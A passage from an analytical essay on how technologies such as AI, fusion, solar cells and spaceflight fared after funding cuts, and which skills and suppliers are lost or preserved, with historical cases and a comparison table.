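These technologies also had sponsors that could afford the next step. A solar factory cost a few million dollars, and CERN could reuse a tunnel it already had. A new generation of chips cost billions, but the companies that built it were earning billions. The Super Collider was too expensive even for the United States, and the accelerator frontier advanced only when another sponsor took a smaller step.

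Whether a technology kept its earlier pace depended on whether the remaining funders needed it to improve. Intel's profits depended on releasing the next generation of chips on time, so it protected the work needed to do so. A calculator maker gained almost nothing from cheaper solar electricity, and the owner of an unused optical cable had no need for a faster one. Their money kept factories and networks running, but gave suppliers much less reason to advance the technology.

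## What happened to AI when its funding collapsed before

Governments and companies sharply cut support for artificial intelligence several times between the 1960s and the early 1990s. The worst periods became known as AI winters. Some research stopped for a decade or more, but chess programs and speech recognition kept improving.

### Machine translation after 1966

In the 1950s the US military, the CIA and the National Science Foundation began paying for research on translating Russian documents by computer. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results. ALPAC concluded in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Editors still had to correct the output by hand. At one Air Force centre, translation by computer took 109 days, while outside contractors took at least 65. Human translators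 were also plentiful: one agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month.

The committee put government spending on machine translation at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996) argues in *ALPAC* that $12 million to $13 million is closer, because some of the money went to computer equipment and unrelated research. Most American government funding for machine translation then disappeared for about twenty years.

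Slow progress was a cause of this cut as well as a result. The universities of Washington and Michigan had ended their projects in 1962 and Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown University had received no money after 1963. Other work outlasted the report. Laboratories in Tennessee and Italy were already using Georgetown's system. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and Texas started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. ALPAC (1966) also proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, more than the government had been spending on translation.

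### Britain and DARPA in the 1970s

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by James Lighthill, a mathematician best known for his work on fluids. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he praised factory automation and the use of computers in psychology and neurology, but dismissed research into AI for its own sake. The council wanted a critical report. Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, shows that it steered Lighthill early on. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that it wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre.

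Michie's ambitious robotics work suffered most. Other AI research in Edinburgh continued, including work on the programming language Prolog. Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped lead the revival of neural networks, was a doctoral student there when Lighthill's report appeared. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, though he had an obvious motive to defend it. In 1983 the British government launched Alvey, a £350 million computing programme that included AI.

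In the United States, most AI money came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at a time when the military was withdrawing from basic research in universities. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, demanded practical results. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that he held the computing office's total budget flat while basic research's share fell from about 60% to about 40%. This shift reduced funding for basic AI research.

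The clearest termination was in speech recognition. DARPA had spent $3 million a year on it since 1971 and planned a second five-year programme, but dropped that programme after a dispute over whether the first had met its goals, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Robotics also lost money, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. But DARPA's director, George Heilmeier, supported computer networks, a simulated Navy command centre and Lisp machines, which were computers designed to run the programming language that most AI researchers used.

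Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter. Membership of the main American association for AI researchers, a section of the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Interest in a field can grow while its laboratories lose grants and shrink, but the figures suggest that the cuts mainly hurt the few elite laboratories that had depended on DARPA.

### The crash after 1987

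Funding returned in the early 1980s, when companies began selling expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human specialists. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of $1 billion, partly in response to a Japanese plan for intelligent computers. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

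The commercial market failed first. Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems became fast enough to run Lisp at a much lower price, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Expert systems also cost more than buyers had expected. Digital Equipment Corporation said two of its systems saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems (Haigh, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Communications of the ACM). Few companies could afford that. Most of the start-ups vanished, though programmers kept writing rule-based software under other names.

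Strategic Computing suffered two different funding cuts. The first came in 1986, under a deficit-reduction law Congress had passed in December 1985. Within months, Strategic Computing funding for DARPA's main computing office fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. Because the law had nothing to do with progress in AI, this cut is better evidence than the second of what losing money does. Carnegie Mellon University bought one experimental self-driving vehicle instead of five, and several projects never received the parallel computers their planners had expected. Even so, Carnegie Mellon's speech recognition system went from handling 250 words in 1986 to 1,000 in 1987.

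The second cut was based on a judgement about the technology. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office in late 1987, thought computers were too slow for AI and the field lacked the necessary ideas. He compared the effort to trying to row to the Moon. By 1989 he had reduced the budget for AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million. He ended the Army's autonomous vehicle project and cut expert systems, but raised funding for speech recognition, parallel computers and Carnegie Mellon's vehicle.

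### Chess and speech across the gaps

Chess ratings are one of the few measures of AI capability that cover all these years. Players and programs are rated on their results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in their games. The ratings below are approximate.

| Year | Program | Built at | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 1,500 |
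| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | Northwestern University | 2,000 |
| 1983 | Belle | Bell Labs | 2,250 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | Carnegie Mellon University | 2,550 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | IBM | 2,800 |

Computer chess ratings rose by 45 to 50 points a year until 1989, with no visible break in the 1970s, and by about 30 a year after that. Deep Blue had no official rating, but in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800.

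Faster computers account for much of this steadiness. A chess program looks ahead by examining possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. In 1982 Ken Thompson, one of the designers of the chess machine Belle, measured a gain of roughly 200 rating points for each extra move Belle looked ahead, counting each side's move separately. Each extra move multiplies the positions to examine by about six, so a computer twice as fast gains perhaps 50 to 80 points. If speed doubles every 18 to 24 months, the rating rises by about 25 to 50 points a year, close to the actual record.

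Progress in speech recognition is harder to track because the tests changed. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, a product of DARPA's first programme, could handle 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5% of sentences, spoken by five people. The 1987 system handled 1,000 words with 95% accuracy. It had the harder task of recognising speakers it had never heard, but its vocabulary was no larger after eleven years. Progress seems to have slowed, and DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale between 1976 and 1984.

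IBM kept working on speech recognition in those years. James and Janet Baker joined it from the DARPA programme in 1975. Their method used large samples of speech and text, instead of rules of grammar, to estimate which words were likely to follow one another. Their program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and took about an hour to decode one sentence. By 1984 IBM had a system with 5,000 words, but a mainframe still had to work overnight on each sentence.

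Progress was faster in the early 1990s, after the expert-systems crash. On a standard test in which people read newspaper articles aloud, the best speech-recognition systems got roughly 15% of words wrong in 1992 and about 7% in 1994. In 1997 the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, sold a dictation program for personal computers with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Yet attendance at AI conferences was still falling, and it reached its lowest point in about 1999, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in *Communications of the ACM*.

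Both measures probably make the winters look milder than they were. Chess and speech survived partly because companies such as IBM and Bell Labs saw a commercial or promotional use for them. Machine translation and general-purpose robots had fewer other funders, and nobody has a comparable record for them.

### Who kept paying

AI researchers depended on computers that other people paid to improve. In the 1950s the US government owned or used more than half the computers in the country, but by 1975 its share was 5%. Banks, manufacturers and, later, households bought the rest. Roland and Shiman point out that companies competing in the personal computer market eventually spent far more on research than DARPA spent on its billion-dollar programme. A laboratory with a frozen budget could therefore buy a much faster machine every few years.

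The cheap workstations that ruined the makers of Lisp machines also helped neural networks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn some simple patterns, and most AI researchers lost interest in neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. It works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error.

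Useful projects in this field could cost very little. Three researchers wrote the 1986 paper. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that can retain information over long sequences, such as sentences. Almost two decades later, Google used it for speech recognition and translation. Bell Labs developed networks that read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial machines were using them to process bank cheques.

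Public money also helped. Schwartz began a small neural-network programme at DARPA while he was cutting funding for expert systems. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported Hinton after he moved to Toronto in 1987, and from 2004 it spent well under C$1 million a year on a network of researchers he led. That was enough to keep the people and ideas together, but a modern frontier model costs hundreds of times as much to train.

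### Did the cuts delay AI by decades?

One view is that AI would have arrived decades earlier if funders had been more patient. The strongest evidence for some delay is that good ideas went unused. Paul Werbos described how to train neural networks by backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, twelve years before the method became widely known. Lack of funding was only part of the reason, because most AI researchers also considered neural networks a dead end. In 2009, Hinton and two students working at Microsoft took a few months to match a speech recognition system that the company had been developing for more than a decade. A larger field would probably have tried this sooner.

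The alternative view is that researchers needed faster computers whatever their budgets. One way to test this is to estimate how long a computer from the 1980s would have taken to train AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and started the present boom. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which two graphics chips performed in under a week. The Connection Machine 2, a leading parallel computer of the late 1980s, performed between 2 billion and 10 billion operations a second on large problems, so one training run would have taken between 18 months and seven and a half years. Researchers also need many runs to find a method that works, and AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, which would have been very hard to assemble before the web.

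More generous AI budgets could not have closed that gap. Doubling a laboratory's budget would have doubled the computing it could buy, but falling chip prices did the same about every two years. Large computing budgets would have helped most in the final years before a method became affordable. Programmable graphics chips became practical for such work in about 2007, five years before AlexNet, so sustained funding might have brought the breakthrough forward by several years, though a gain of several decades seems very unlikely.

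The same reasoning applies to machine translation. IBM's successful statistical method of the late 1980s needed large collections of translated text in electronic form and far more computing than researchers had in 1966. The funding cut that followed the ALPAC report may have deprived the field of a generation of specialists, but it probably did not delay good translation by twenty years.

This explanation depends on computers improving without AI funding. In 1988 all US federal spending on AI research came to less than 1% of world chip sales, so chipmakers could have lost all of it without changing their plans. Today AI drives demand for the most advanced chips. By late 2025 large technology companies were each spending between $72 billion and $125 billion a year on AI chips and data centres, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. A collapse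 in AI funding now would also remove much of the money that pays for faster chips.

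## How skills and suppliers are lost, and what preserves them

When funding for a technology ends, its engineers find other jobs and its suppliers close production lines. Some of what they knew disappears because nobody wrote it down. If enough disappears, a slowdown can turn into a stall, or the technology can be lost. How likely that is depends on how quickly skills fade and how much it costs to keep them.

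### Forgetting on an assembly line

The best-known estimate comes from *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard's study of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed built 250 of these aircraft at widely varying rates, delivering 41 in 1974, 8 in 1978 and 28 in 1981. The labour needed for each aircraft fell steeply at first, as Wright's law predicts. But when output dropped in the later 1970s, labour per aircraft rose, even though Lockheed had more experience building them than ever.

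Benkard explained the rise by letting experience fade:

E(next month) = δ × E(this month) + aircraft built this month

Here E is the stock of useful experience, and δ is the share that survives from one month to the next. Wright's law assumes that δ is 1. Benkard estimated it at about 0.96, which means that about 39% of experience is lost in a year.

Applying that rate to Lockheed's deliveries gives a stock of experience worth about 56 aircraft at the end of 1974 and 29 at the end of 1978. If labour per aircraft falls by 20% with each doubling of experience, as in Wright's original study, halving the stock raises it by 25%. Without forgetting, labour per aircraft would have fallen by about 14% over the same four years.

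Other economists think Benkard's estimate is too high. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. They looked at costs around strikes, when assembly workers stop work but managers stay. Costs rose slightly, then quickly returned to normal. They found that shortages of parts and labour explained much of the cost increase that Benkard had attributed to forgetting, though for the L-1011 they had no direct data on parts and used a substitute measure.

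The strike evidence is less reassuring about a funding cut, which can remove managers and engineers as well as assembly workers. If parts shortages caused some of the extra cost, a cut can still raise costs through suppliers, who may be unable to expand again when orders return.

If Benkard's rate applied to a whole technology, a smaller cut would be enough to cause decline. In the example of a technology that triples every year, raising the share lost each year from 10% to 39% means that a cut of about 70%, instead of 92%, would make it decline at once. Applying the rate this broadly is probably too pessimistic, because assembly skills fade faster than designs, which survive on paper.

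### Designing nuclear weapons

Even a complete design may not be enough to rebuild a technology, because the work may also require tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. People acquire it by practising, usually alongside someone who already has it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that the ability to make nuclear weapons could partly disappear if designers retired without training successors.

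The two sociologists interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. Knowing when to trust the program took experience. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and that the country had only about fifty good designers. One designer had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook and failed.

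Some of this testimony was self-interested, since the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. The history of attempts to copy the bomb is better evidence. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. The description let them explore fewer designs, but they still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that many.

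Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so the four years overstate how long the design skills took to acquire. Every country that followed the United States also seems to have succeeded in its first test explosion. If tacit knowledge were indispensable, some of those tests should have failed. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, accept that a determined group could build a crude weapon fairly quickly. A team that has lost its experts can apparently build a basic version much sooner than it can match the best versions.

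### Fogbank

The United States briefly lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 submarine warhead. The government made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled all the facilities for making it except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, began a programme to extend their lives, which required more Fogbank. By then almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had kept few records, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

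The agency recognised the danger and planned to practise in the pilot plant while it built a new factory. Then it moved the money to other warheads, so work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003. Work resumed in 2004, but the new factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

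Los Alamos later attributed the failure partly to the loss of an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original material had depended on the impurity, but nobody had known that, and the new factory's better cleaning process removed it. Even perfect records of what the first workers thought they were doing would not have prevented this.

The problems cost $69 million. Fixing production cost $22 million, and developing a substitute material cost $23 million. The other $24 million kept the plant that assembles the warheads on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. That was around 1% of what the agency expected the whole programme to cost in 2006.

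GAO put much of the blame on management, noting that the factory's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposed using the episode as an argument for new weapons, thought poor planning mattered at least as much as lost skills. Both explanations fit the history, since a better-run programme would have used the extra year to relearn the process. The weapons agency's review of an earlier warhead had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. The agency eventually managed to make Fogbank again, and says the new material is at least as good as the old.

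### What survived of the Saturn V

The Saturn V blueprints exist on microfilm in Alabama, and federal archives in Georgia hold about 82 cubic metres of Saturn documents, according to a 2000 NASA statement cited in Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?* (2017). The popular story that NASA lost or destroyed the plans is mostly wrong.

The surviving Saturn V documents are not enough to rebuild the rocket. The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, based on searches of several archives, found large gaps and concluded that a complete set had never existed. Contractors kept most of the detailed documents at their own sites and had no duty to preserve them once their contracts ended. They also scrapped the tools, including the frames that held fuel tanks ten metres across. *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans?* (2008) quotes Paul Shawcross of NASA's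 Inspector General's office as saying that the real obstacle was the hundreds of thousands of parts that nobody makes any more.

NASA did deliberately preserve the rocket's main engine, the F-1. Its manufacturer, Rocketdyne, compiled twenty volumes of technical material and recorded interviews with the engine's builders about difficult parts and the tricks they had learned. Several complete engines stayed in storage. In 1992 Rocketdyne found that it still employed 248 people with F-1 experience and that another 76 retired staff were available. It estimated that restarting production of an improved version would cost $315 million, compared with $1.77 billion to develop the original, both in 1991 dollars. The company had already restarted production of an engine for the Delta rocket after a 21-year gap.

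Nobody tested the estimate, because NASA never ordered the engines. Rocketdyne also had an interest in making a restart look affordable. Still, 18% of the original cost is a useful rough figure for rebuilding a technology when its records, hardware and some of its people survive. Two decades later far fewer of those people were left, and NASA engineers took apart stored F-1 engines to understand how they worked. *Blast from the Past* describes how they removed a component from an engine in the Smithsonian and another from NASA's store, and fired one of the components for 20 seconds.

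By then engineers would have wanted a new design rather than another Saturn V, because welding, materials and computer-controlled machining had all improved. Losing knowledge of an old design does less harm when related industries keep advancing, although the new design still needs a team that can build rockets of that size.

### Small grants after the Soviet collapse

Keeping people in a field can be cheap. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union had roughly as many scientists as North America. When it broke up in 1991, public research funding collapsed, and some scientists earned as little as $7 a month or went unpaid. Dezhina and Graham (2002) report that many leading scientists emigrated and thousands of others left science. By 1993 Russian universities had lost about 35% of their researchers and industrial laboratories about 31%, but the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the best basic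 research, had lost only 6.5%.

In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation's first programme gave $500, about a year's salary, to basic researchers who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. More than 26,000 researchers received the grant, at a total cost of about $13 million. The foundation gave a further $1,000 to the teams of the scientists with the most influential papers.

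Soros wanted to distribute the money within months, so the rule was simple. The simple rule also made the programme unusually easy to evaluate. A scientist with three papers got $500 and one with two papers got nothing, although the two were probably very similar. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists just above and just below the cutoff. It also used difference in differences, in case those above the cutoff were already a little more productive.

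The $500 grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff and kept more of them in science. The effect on staying in science was strongest outside Moscow, where salaries were lower and there were fewer other jobs. In Moscow the grants discouraged emigration. The team grants also raised publications, but seem to have made emigration easier, probably because scientists who kept publishing could still find jobs abroad. According to the published version (2017), the effects were long-lasting.

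These results apply to scientists with about three papers in five years, who were not necessarily doing the most important work. Doubling a small number of papers also adds few in total. The grants were cheap because wages had collapsed, and $500 would have made little difference to an American physicist. Even so, Ganguli's explanation probably holds more widely. A grant has a much larger effect when there is almost no other money than when a researcher can apply elsewhere.

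The grants helped keep researchers at work. Basic researchers can continue for a while with old equipment, and mathematicians need hardly any. Grants of a year's salary would not have kept a rocket factory or a chip plant open, and the number of papers is not enough to determine whether Soviet science stayed at the frontier in any field. Emigration took knowledge out of the country but not necessarily out of the field, since a physicist who moved to Boston could keep using it there.

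### Which AI skills would fade

Nobody has measured how fast AI skills decay, so we can only infer how these cases apply to AI. The parts of AI technology least likely to be lost are those stored as files in many places, such as published papers, open code and released model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These still need some upkeep, since training code written for one generation of chips may run badly on the next until someone adapts it.

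The skill of running very large computing clusters looks much more fragile. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Each time, engineers have to find the fault, restart the run and keep the problem from recurring. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 128 chips would run for about two weeks between interruptions, so its operators would get little practice. If no one could afford large clusters for several years, I would expect this skill to fade as Benkard describes, which at his rate would leave only 37% after two years.

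Records would help, as they did for the F-1. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers had kept while training OPT-175B, recording the faults they met and how they responded. Most companies keep such notes private.

If one AI company closed, rivals would hire its staff and learn its unpublished training methods from them. If the whole field shrank, many of those people would leave AI, and the methods would survive only in company files. Those files would still preserve more than the Fogbank workers' records did, because the code, settings and data for a training run describe nearly every step, including steps whose importance nobody understood. A company that kept all three could probably repeat an old run. The Soviet experience with Fuchs's description suggests that the next, larger run would be harder, since the team would need to redo many experiments to learn why the old settings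 worked.

AI can also preserve skills in a way that earlier technologies could not. A model that can write training code and diagnose faults contains some of its makers' know-how, and anyone with the model file can copy it. It is uncertain how much of an expert's judgement the model captures, and experts would still be needed to check.

Chip supply most closely resembles the Saturn V, because it depends on factories, tools and specialised suppliers. Makers of phones and computers would keep paying for advanced chips, which would protect the basic manufacturing process. Parts of the supply chain that mainly serve AI, such as high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor) and the equipment that joins it to the processor, are more exposed. If AI orders collapsed, manufacturers could convert those production lines to other products, and might need a year or more to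 convert them back.

Keeping a core team would cost little compared with the machines it uses. Two hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, about 0.5% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure. But to keep their skills current, the engineers would also need a large cluster to practise on.

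## What separates the technologies that stalled from those that did not

Fusion kept most of its physicists through two decades of cuts, and its record still stopped rising. Surviving skills alone therefore can't explain why some technologies stalled and others did not. The histories suggest seven conditions to test:

- Other payer: a sponsor, customer or rival country keeps paying when the main funder leaves.
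- Market below the frontier: customers buy versions that fall short of the best, and their money supports the same factories and engineers.
- Affordable next step: someone still in the field can pay for the smallest useful project.
- Shared input: other industries buy, and so pay to improve, the component that progress most depends on.
- Skills: enough experienced people stay in the field to continue.
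- Size of the cut: how much money the main funder withdrew, and for how long.
- Existing capacity: machines or stock that the field bought before the cut.

Some of the scores below are judgements, especially those for skills and shared inputs.

| Case | Other payer | Market below the frontier | Affordable next step | Shared input | Skills survived | Main funder's cut | Existing capacity | Result |
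|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon flight | No | No | No | No | Few | About two-thirds, 1966–75 | Rockets for four more years | Stall |
| Supersonic airliners | Britain, France, Soviet Union | No | No | Partly | Partly | Total in the US, 1971 | 14 Concordes in service | Stall |
| Magnetic fusion | Japan, Europe | No | No | No | Mostly | About 70%, 1977–99 | Tokamaks from the early 1980s | Stall |
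| Solar cells | Japan, small buyers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | 84%, 1980–89 | Factories | Slowdown |
| Chips | Leading chipmakers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 29% of capital spending, 2001 | Too many old factories | Little effect |
| Optical fibre | Surviving networks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | About half, 2000–03 | Over 90% of fibre idle | Slowdown |
| Accelerators | CERN | No | With a reused tunnel | No | Yes | Largest project ended, 1993 | Tevatron, CERN's tunnel | Slowdown |
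| Earlier AI | IBM, Bell Labs, others | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | About a third, twice, 1986–89 | Little needed | Chess steady, speech slower |

### Who wants the next step, and can pay for it

The Moon flights, which had no other funder, ended completely, but supersonic airliners and magnetic fusion stalled even though they had other funders. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet* describes how Britain tried to persuade the United States to share the cost of a supersonic airliner, then turned to France. The two governments paid for Concorde, but neither paid for a successor. In fusion, Japan and the European Union were each outspending the United States by 1999 but could not beat the American record.

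The condition works better if the other payer has its own reason to want the next machine. In the United States, magnetic fusion lost about 70% of its budget between 1977 and 1999, but in the last four of those years weapons-budget spending on laser fusion rose from $165 million to $447 million in 1992 dollars, according to *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, a table from PPPL, the Princeton laboratory that ran TFTR. Laser fusion passed breakeven in 2022, and magnetic fusion still has not. The physics differs, so money is not the only possible reason.

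Other countries may be slow to take over. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that these clusters rarely move abroad when regulation crushes them. Its main example is nuclear power, where countries that still build reactors use types that engineers developed before 1970. Solar cells are a counterexample, since Japanese manufacturers overtook American ones within a few years of the cuts. Japan already had a research programme and calculator makers who wanted the cells.

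Whether a technology had a market below the frontier correctly predicts whether it stalled in seven of the eight cases. Accelerators are the exception. Hospitals buy large numbers of small accelerators to treat cancer, but those sales don't pay for colliders, which European governments funded under a treaty.

Customer interest also doesn't always lead to sales. Sixteen airlines once held options on 74 Concordes, according to American Heritage, but only two, both state-owned, bought any. Invention & Technology's *The Other Ssts* adds that they paid far less than the list price for some of them. Airlines did want slower aircraft, but the Boeing 747 competed with Concorde and contributed nothing to it. Boeing later gave up another largely government-funded supersonic project. Its spokesman explained, "we can't close the price-cost loop".

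Whether the next step was affordable separates the stalled technologies from the others in all eight cases, but partly because it is easy to call a project affordable after somebody has paid for it. A fairer test compares the step's price with the sponsor's yearly budget in advance. ITER will cost roughly fifty times the entire 1999 American fusion budget, adjusted for inflation. Intel spent $7.3 billion on factories and equipment in 2001 alone, more than enough to bring in a new generation of chips.

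Cost alone does not explain why Apollo ended. NASA's reduced budget could not cover a flight beyond the Moon, but it could have covered more landings. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the whole programme at $309 billion in 2025 dollars, and NASA had spent most of that by 1970. Two finished Moon rockets were still left on the ground. NASA's 1973 budget proposal stated that Apollo's "planned objectives" had "been accomplished" and asked for no more money. Chips and accelerators, then, kept going because they had a funder who could afford the next step and also wanted it.

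### Conditions that affect timing

Having a shared input, one that other buyers also pay to improve, does not distinguish the technologies that stalled from those that did not. Chips and accelerators kept advancing without much help from a shared input, while supersonic airliners stalled even though air forces were paying to improve jet engines. A shared input does help explain how a field can progress on very little money. Chess programs improved through the AI winters because banks and households were paying for faster computers.

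Loss of skills appears to separate the stalled technologies from the others in seven cases, with fusion as the exception, but in the other two stalls much of that loss came after the work had stopped. A workforce can also shrink a lot while the work continues. *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, reports that the number of people working on Apollo launches fell from 17,000 in 1968 to half that by the middle of 1970, and NASA landed four more crews on the Moon after that. Skills probably matter more for how long a restart takes than for whether a technology stalls.

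Even fusion kept only some of its skills. *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the American programme concentrated on tokamaks and gave up many worthwhile efforts, which narrowed its base of science and institutions. A field can therefore keep its experts in the leading design while losing the people who might have found a better one.

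The size of a funding cut is a poor predictor of whether a technology stalls. Solar cells lost 84% of their federal research budget, a larger share than NASA or magnetic fusion lost, and kept improving. The total money reaching solar manufacturers fell far less, because calculator makers and telephone companies replaced the subsidised buyers. A forecaster who looks only at the main funder will overestimate the damage to a technology with many customers.

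The length of a cut seems more useful, since chip spending recovered within a few years and fusion's cuts lasted two decades. But length is known only afterwards, and it also depends on whether the technology looks worth funding again. A stall can therefore prolong a cut as well as result from it.

Existing capacity delays the effect of a cut. In August 1968, NASA refused to order parts for more Moon rockets, according to its *50 Years Ago*, and every crewed flight to the Moon came later. Anyone judging the cut by the record for human distance from Earth would have seen no harm for years.

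Old machines also need money to run. In January 1996 the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1996) reported a government committee's conclusion that, if the fusion programme had to run on $250 million a year, TFTR would have to shut down during the 1997 fiscal year. TFTR had just set the tokamak record. Optical fibre had a different problem, because excess capacity left owners of idle cable with little reason to buy better equipment.

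### How weak the evidence is

Eight cases are too few to test seven conditions. If coin tosses decided the scores, each condition would match at least seven of the eight results about one time in 28, and there would be a 22% chance that at least one of the seven conditions did so. Three conditions matched that well (market, affordable next step and skills), but they overlap, because a project that nobody can afford tends to lack customers and lose its engineers. The scoring was also done after the results were known, which makes good matches easier to find.

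Most of the technologies were already in technical trouble before their funding was cut. Boeing won the American supersonic contract in December 1966 with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but abandoned that design 22 months later because the aircraft would have been too heavy to carry a profitable load. That delayed the expected entry into service to 1978, and Congress cancelled the project in 1971. Fusion's progress had slowed by the 1980s, and optical fibre was close to a technical limit when the telecom industry crashed. The cuts to Apollo and the 1986 deficit-reduction cut to DARPA's computing budget were the least connected to technical progress. Moon flight stalled and AI did not, which is consistent with the other-payer condition, but two cases can't establish a rule.

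These cases are also famous, so they may not be typical of stalls. As a rough check, AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects eleven series, including locomotives, bridges, lasers and superconductors, and finds 18 plateaus that lasted 21 years on average. In two of the 18, growth in particle accelerator energy slowed but did not stop.

Only one of the plateaus, the end of Moon flight, clearly follows a large cut by a main funder. Four others began between 1939 and 1943, when the Second World War redirected research. Many of the rest had technical or commercial causes. Lasers, for example, raised the greatest intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but that record did not improve for 19 years after 1976. So a stall of two decades is fairly ordinary even without a funding shock, and some of the stalls in the table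 might have happened anyway.

AI Impacts chose these series to show that progress can stop, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does. They include no solar cells, chips or AI. The researchers identified plateaus by looking at the graphs, and they did not mark one for accelerators after 1986, although the record energy barely rose until 2009. Someone else could reasonably call that a stall. The market below the frontier would then sort all eight cases correctly, and the shared input would do slightly better than before. Another payer, an affordable next step and surviving skills would each sort one fewer case correctly.

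### Whether lost progress comes back

The idea-production function implies that a temporary freeze does little lasting harm if research input returns to its old path. In practice, funding usually returns late and follows a different path. When people flew to the Moon again after more than half a century, they beat the old record for distance from Earth by less than 2%. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) reports that Boom hopes to begin commercial flights in 2030 with an aircraft slower than Concorde.

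Fusion may do better. Banks (2026) reported in July, in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, that most fusion companies still expect private firms to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. But big machines take time to build whatever the budget. Workers had installed six of the nine sections of ITER's plasma chamber by the end of July, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and the last is due in about a year.

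Solar cells came closest to a full recovery, but only when price is measured against installed capacity. From 1980 to 1987, the price of a module fell by 25% each time installed capacity doubled. At that rate, a module would have cost about $0.24 per watt in 2022. The actual price was $0.26, despite two decades of much slower improvement. Part of the later drop came from prices falling back towards costs after the shortages of the 2000s. The price never caught up with its earlier yearly trend, since it would have been under $0.04 per watt by 2022 if it had kept falling by 15% a year, as it did in the early 1980s.

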